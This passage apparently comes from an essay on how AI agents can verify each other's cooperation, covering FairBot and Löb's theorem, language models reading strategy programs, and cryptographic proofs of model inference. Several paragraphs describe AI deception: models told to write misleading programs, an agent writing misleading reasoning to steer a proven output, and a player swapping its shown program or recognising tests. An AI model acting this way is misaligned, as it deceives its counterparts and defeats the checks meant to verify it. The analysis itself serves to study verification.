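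The equality check fails if the programs' texts differ at all. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that adding a comment to one program makes the two defect against each other, although comments don't affect what a program does. Writing one program in Python and the other in C++ has the same result. According to LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, Howard and McAfee invented the equality check independently in the 1980s. Howard wrote his in BASIC and McAfee wrote his in the notation of mathematical logic, so their programs would have defected against each other.

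B could submit a program that accepts any text on a list instead of just one. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) object in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* that the program's designer must then work out in advance which programs are worth cooperating with. Two programs also can't each contain the other's full text, since each would have to be longer than the other, so the lists would have to describe types of program. If A and B can communicate beforehand, agreeing on a standard text for both to submit is simpler.

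Language models can already read and write short strategic programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave twelve models the code of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best. It was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers removed the comments and disguised the programs' names, and 84 percent when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless one. The models made more mistakes on programs that chose partly at random.

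With the payoffs in that study, conditional cooperation needs an accuracy of at least 71 percent, so 88 percent would be enough if errors were equally common for cooperators and defectors and B couldn't find them in advance. But A doesn't have to rely on reading programs this short. It can run them, which takes very little compute and is how the researchers obtained the correct answers.

In a second experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each program received its opponent's code as input and played a game of ten moves. The models then saw each other's code and the results, and wrote new programs for the next game, ten times in all. The programs analysed their opponent's code most in the first game and much less afterwards, because the models came to rely on adjusting their programs between games. A could not do this in a single encounter, since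 there would be no later game. Some copies were instructed to deceive and wrote programs meant to mislead, but they did not earn substantially more than their opponents.

### Proving that the rival will cooperate

A's program can cooperate with programs different from itself by searching for a proof of what they will do. FairBot, which appeared in the earlier game with modelling penalties, does this. Barasz and colleagues designed it to cooperate only if it can prove that its opponent will.

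Two FairBots cooperate with each other if they can consider long enough proofs, even though each needs proof that the other will cooperate before it cooperates itself. When Critch and colleagues put this case to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members, about 95 percent predicted that both proof searches would end without a proof and both programs would defect. The argument that they cooperate uses a sentence, L, that refers to itself: "If L has a proof, both FairBots cooperate."

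1. Suppose that L has a proof. The proof system can then also prove that L has a proof.
2. L, together with the fact that L has a proof, implies that both FairBots cooperate. The system can therefore prove that both cooperate.
3. Each FairBot finds this proof and cooperates.
4. Steps 1 to 3 show that if L has a proof, both FairBots cooperate. This is exactly the content of L, so these steps are a proof of L.
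5. L therefore has a proof, and both FairBots cooperate.

This is an application of Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Under the theorem, a proof system that can prove that a statement is true if it has a proof can also prove the statement itself.

The argument is finite and involves no nested simulation. It relies only on each program cooperating once it finds a proof that the other will. The programs can therefore be written in different languages, and can even use different proof systems if both systems can carry out the argument. No similar argument makes FairBots defect, because a proof of defection has no effect on them. It does affect a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Critch and colleagues proved that two copies of that program defect against each other if they can consider long enough proofs, even though it looks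 more generous than FairBot.

Duclaux and colleagues examined the equilibria among eight programs when modelling carried no penalty. In every equilibrium where both players always cooperate, each submits FairBot at least one ninth of the time. No other program appears in all of these equilibria.

#### How long the proof and the search are

Barasz and colleagues worked mainly with idealised programs that can find proofs of any length. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that consider only proofs of up to k characters. It implies that two FairBots cooperate whenever k is above some threshold, but does not give the threshold's value. The length of the proof they need grows roughly in line with the number of digits in k, so the proof fits within the limit once k is large enough.

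When the two programs differ, Critch's theorem requires A's limit on proof length to increase with the length of B's code. For long programs, the increase must be more than six times that length. If B's 200 gigabytes of weights in the replay example counted as part of its code, A would have to allow for proofs of more than a trillion characters.

Finding a proof can take far longer than checking one. The simplest programs that Critch and colleagues describe try every text in alphabetical order, so their running time grows exponentially with the proof's length. With an alphabet of 100 characters, there are 10⁴⁰ texts of 20 characters. But the theorem holds whatever order the programs search in, and if both try the right proof first, they finish in a fraction of a second. B can therefore find a proof in advance and give it to A along with its program. A then only has to check the proof, which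 takes time roughly proportional to its length.

Proofs can also cover random policies. Suppose each program looks for a proof that the other will cooperate with at least 95 percent probability, and cooperates with 95 percent probability if it finds one. Critch and colleagues proved that both programs cooperate at least 90 percent of the time if the limit on the proof search is large enough.

B should avoid programs that cooperate only because a search for a proof fails. In an example from Duclaux and colleagues, a program defects if it can prove that its opponent is one particular program, and otherwise cooperates. It cooperates with FairBot because it finds no such proof. To prove that the program cooperates, FairBot has to prove, within its own limit, that a search of the same length fails. Whether such a proof fits within the limit depends on an open problem in logic, so FairBot may defect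 against a program that cooperates with it.

#### Why this does not yet work for large neural networks

The argument for FairBot depends on proving that each program will cooperate once it has proof that the other will. This rule is a single line of FairBot's code, but in a large language model any such rule is spread across billions of weights, and no known method can prove that the model will follow it.

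Proving what B will do on one input is no easier. Duclaux and colleagues note that a successful simulation is itself a proof of how a program behaves. The full proof would cover all 4 × 10¹⁵ operations of the replay, so checking it would take at least as long as running B. A shorter proof would need some regularity in the weights that makes most of those operations irrelevant to B's choice. Researchers don't know how to find and prove such regularities in large trained models.

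Formal proofs take a lot of work even for short programs. Duclaux and colleagues wrote theirs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proofs and the theory behind them came to about 159,000 lines, and language-model agents wrote most of them over about two months. The team proved what each program would do instead of running the programs' own proof searches, which would have taken too much computation to be practical.

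### Certificates for a finished decision

B can run its model and then prove what it decided, although it can't prove the decision in advance. B first publishes a commitment to its weights, a short code computed from them that it can't later match to different weights. It then runs the model on an agreed input and produces a cryptographic proof that the committed model gave the resulting output. A checks the proof without running the model. In *NanoZK* (2026), for example, the checker also compares the commitment with the model identity the prover announced.

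The random seed must come from someone other than B, as it does in a system that *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes. If B could choose the seed, it could rerun the model until it got the answer it wanted, and then prove only that run.

These proofs were recently far too slow for a negotiation. In 2025, Karvonen and colleagues cited a system that took about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. They also cited an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-parameter model, plus 23 days to prepare the commitments. The table shows Solberg's results for two models with about 32 billion parameters.

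| Model and number of tokens | Ordinary run (GPU) | B's proof (GPU) | A's check (one processor core) | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 | 1.9 s | 92.5 s | 19 s | 135 MiB |
| Qwen3-32B, 4,096 | 2.3 s | 121.8 s | 27 s | 165 MiB |
| Qwen2.5-32B, 16,384 | 9.6 s | 397.5 s | 40 s | 346 MiB |

B does most of the computing. Its proof takes 41 to 53 times as long as the ordinary run, while A can check it on one core of an ordinary processor. *zkComposer* (2026) describes the same division in commercial services, where the company that runs the model also produces the proof and the customer checks it. At public rental prices, the first proof in the table costs 6.4 cents, which B would pay if cooperation were worth more than that. But if B has only one unit of compute in total, it can use only about a fiftieth of it on the decision itself. In the replay example, that would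 cut its reasoning from 20,000 tokens to about 400.

The ordinary runs are short because these tests used long prompts and only 16 new tokens. The proving time depends on the total length and hardly at all on how much of the text B wrote. If B had written nearly all of the 4,096 tokens itself, at the 37 milliseconds per token that Solberg measured, its reasoning would have taken about 150 seconds, longer than the proof. B would still have to finish reasoning well before the deadline to leave time for the proof and the check, which together take more than seven minutes for 16,384 tokens.

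A certificate applies only to the exact version of the model that B ran. Solberg replaced the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number calculations, which give the same result on every machine and so avoid the rounding differences that can make a replay diverge. But the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most likely token as the original at only 86 percent of positions in a test text. B would therefore have to use the whole-number version for its real decision.

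Each of Solberg's proofs reveals a little about the weights, and about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model. He also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that keeps the weights hidden. It works with a 400-billion-parameter model and processes about 111 tokens a second on one H100 chip. By default, each proof covers only the most likely token after a passage of 1,024 tokens. One token is enough for "cooperate" or "defect", but the proof does not show where the passage came from, so B could write misleading reasoning that leads the model to the answer B wants.

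If A has B's weights, it may not need a certificate, because it can check B's finished reasoning by running the model on it. Solberg's ordinary software took 1.3 seconds to process a prompt of about 4,080 tokens on a GPU, while checking the proof took 19 seconds on a processor core. Certificates are most useful when A lacks the weights or the hardware to run them.

Some methods need less computation because they check only part of the model's run. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, an earlier system, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model and 2.4 seconds to check the proof. The paper's own method examines only the neurons along one path through the network and takes 12 milliseconds to check, but it lacks the usual cryptographic guarantee. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a method that proves a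 sample of the network's layers, and includes one run with a 70-billion-parameter model. If B altered a single layer, proving a random tenth of the layers would detect the change only a tenth of the time.

Proving remains slow without a GPU. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports a proving speed of 57 tokens a minute on a CPU for a model with only 0.27 billion parameters. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes systems for proving language-model inference as early-stage and not yet able to replace ordinary high-speed services.

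### Whether the program shown is the one that acts

None of this helps A if B shows A one program but uses another to choose its action. B's company could also run the right program, see that A will cooperate, and override the program's choice. A certificate doesn't prevent this, because it proves only that the model's output was "cooperate", not that B will cooperate. LaVictoire and colleagues acknowledge that even artificial agents would rarely have access to each other's source code.

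Suppose each player can replace its program with one that looks the same to the other player but can take any action. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if neither player randomises over programs, the equilibrium outcomes are then exactly those of the ordinary game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. This is because B can change its action without changing anything that A's program responds to. Testing B beforehand does not prevent this if B can recognise the tests.

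A doesn't have to detect every switch to deter B. Suppose A detects a switch before acting with probability δ, and defects when it does. If B switches to a program that defects, it gets 4 if A misses the switch and 1 if A detects it, for an average of 4 − 3δ. B gets 3 if it keeps the program it showed, so it gains nothing by switching if δ is at least 1/3. A proof that covers a tenth of the layers falls short of this threshold if B can get the answer it wants by altering a single layer. The calculation assumes that B doesn't know in advance whether A will detect the switch.

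Hardware attestation is one way to detect a switch. The chip that runs B's program measures the code it has loaded and signs the result with a secret key. A then compares the measurement with the program B showed it. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Nvidia's H100 offers this now, but its declared protection does not cover sophisticated physical attacks. That is a serious limit when B's company owns the chip and keeps it in its own building.

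Attestation also covers only what happens on the chip. B's company could run the approved program there, ignore the result and act through another computer. Preventing this would require giving the chip exclusive control of the action, for instance by storing on it the only key that can release B's payment.

The two sides could instead control the deciding programs jointly. In Tennenholtz's model, both players submit their programs to a shared computer, which runs them, so neither player can swap its program after seeing the other's. In one of his examples, two programmers each decide whether to share private disk space. If the shared computer also controls access to the disks, neither programmer can override their program's decision. But Tennenholtz points out that the shared computer may run the programs without carrying out their choices. If each player carries out its own action, it can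 still ignore what its program chose.

Joint control works best for actions that a computer can complete at once, such as releasing a payment. If the companies have to honour a plan over several months, each will have chances to defect later. Both must also trust whoever runs the shared computer. If they trust an operator that much, they could give it a contract that takes effect once both have signed, and neither would need to predict the other. A program like FairBot is more flexible than a contract, because it can cooperate with opponents its designer never anticipated.
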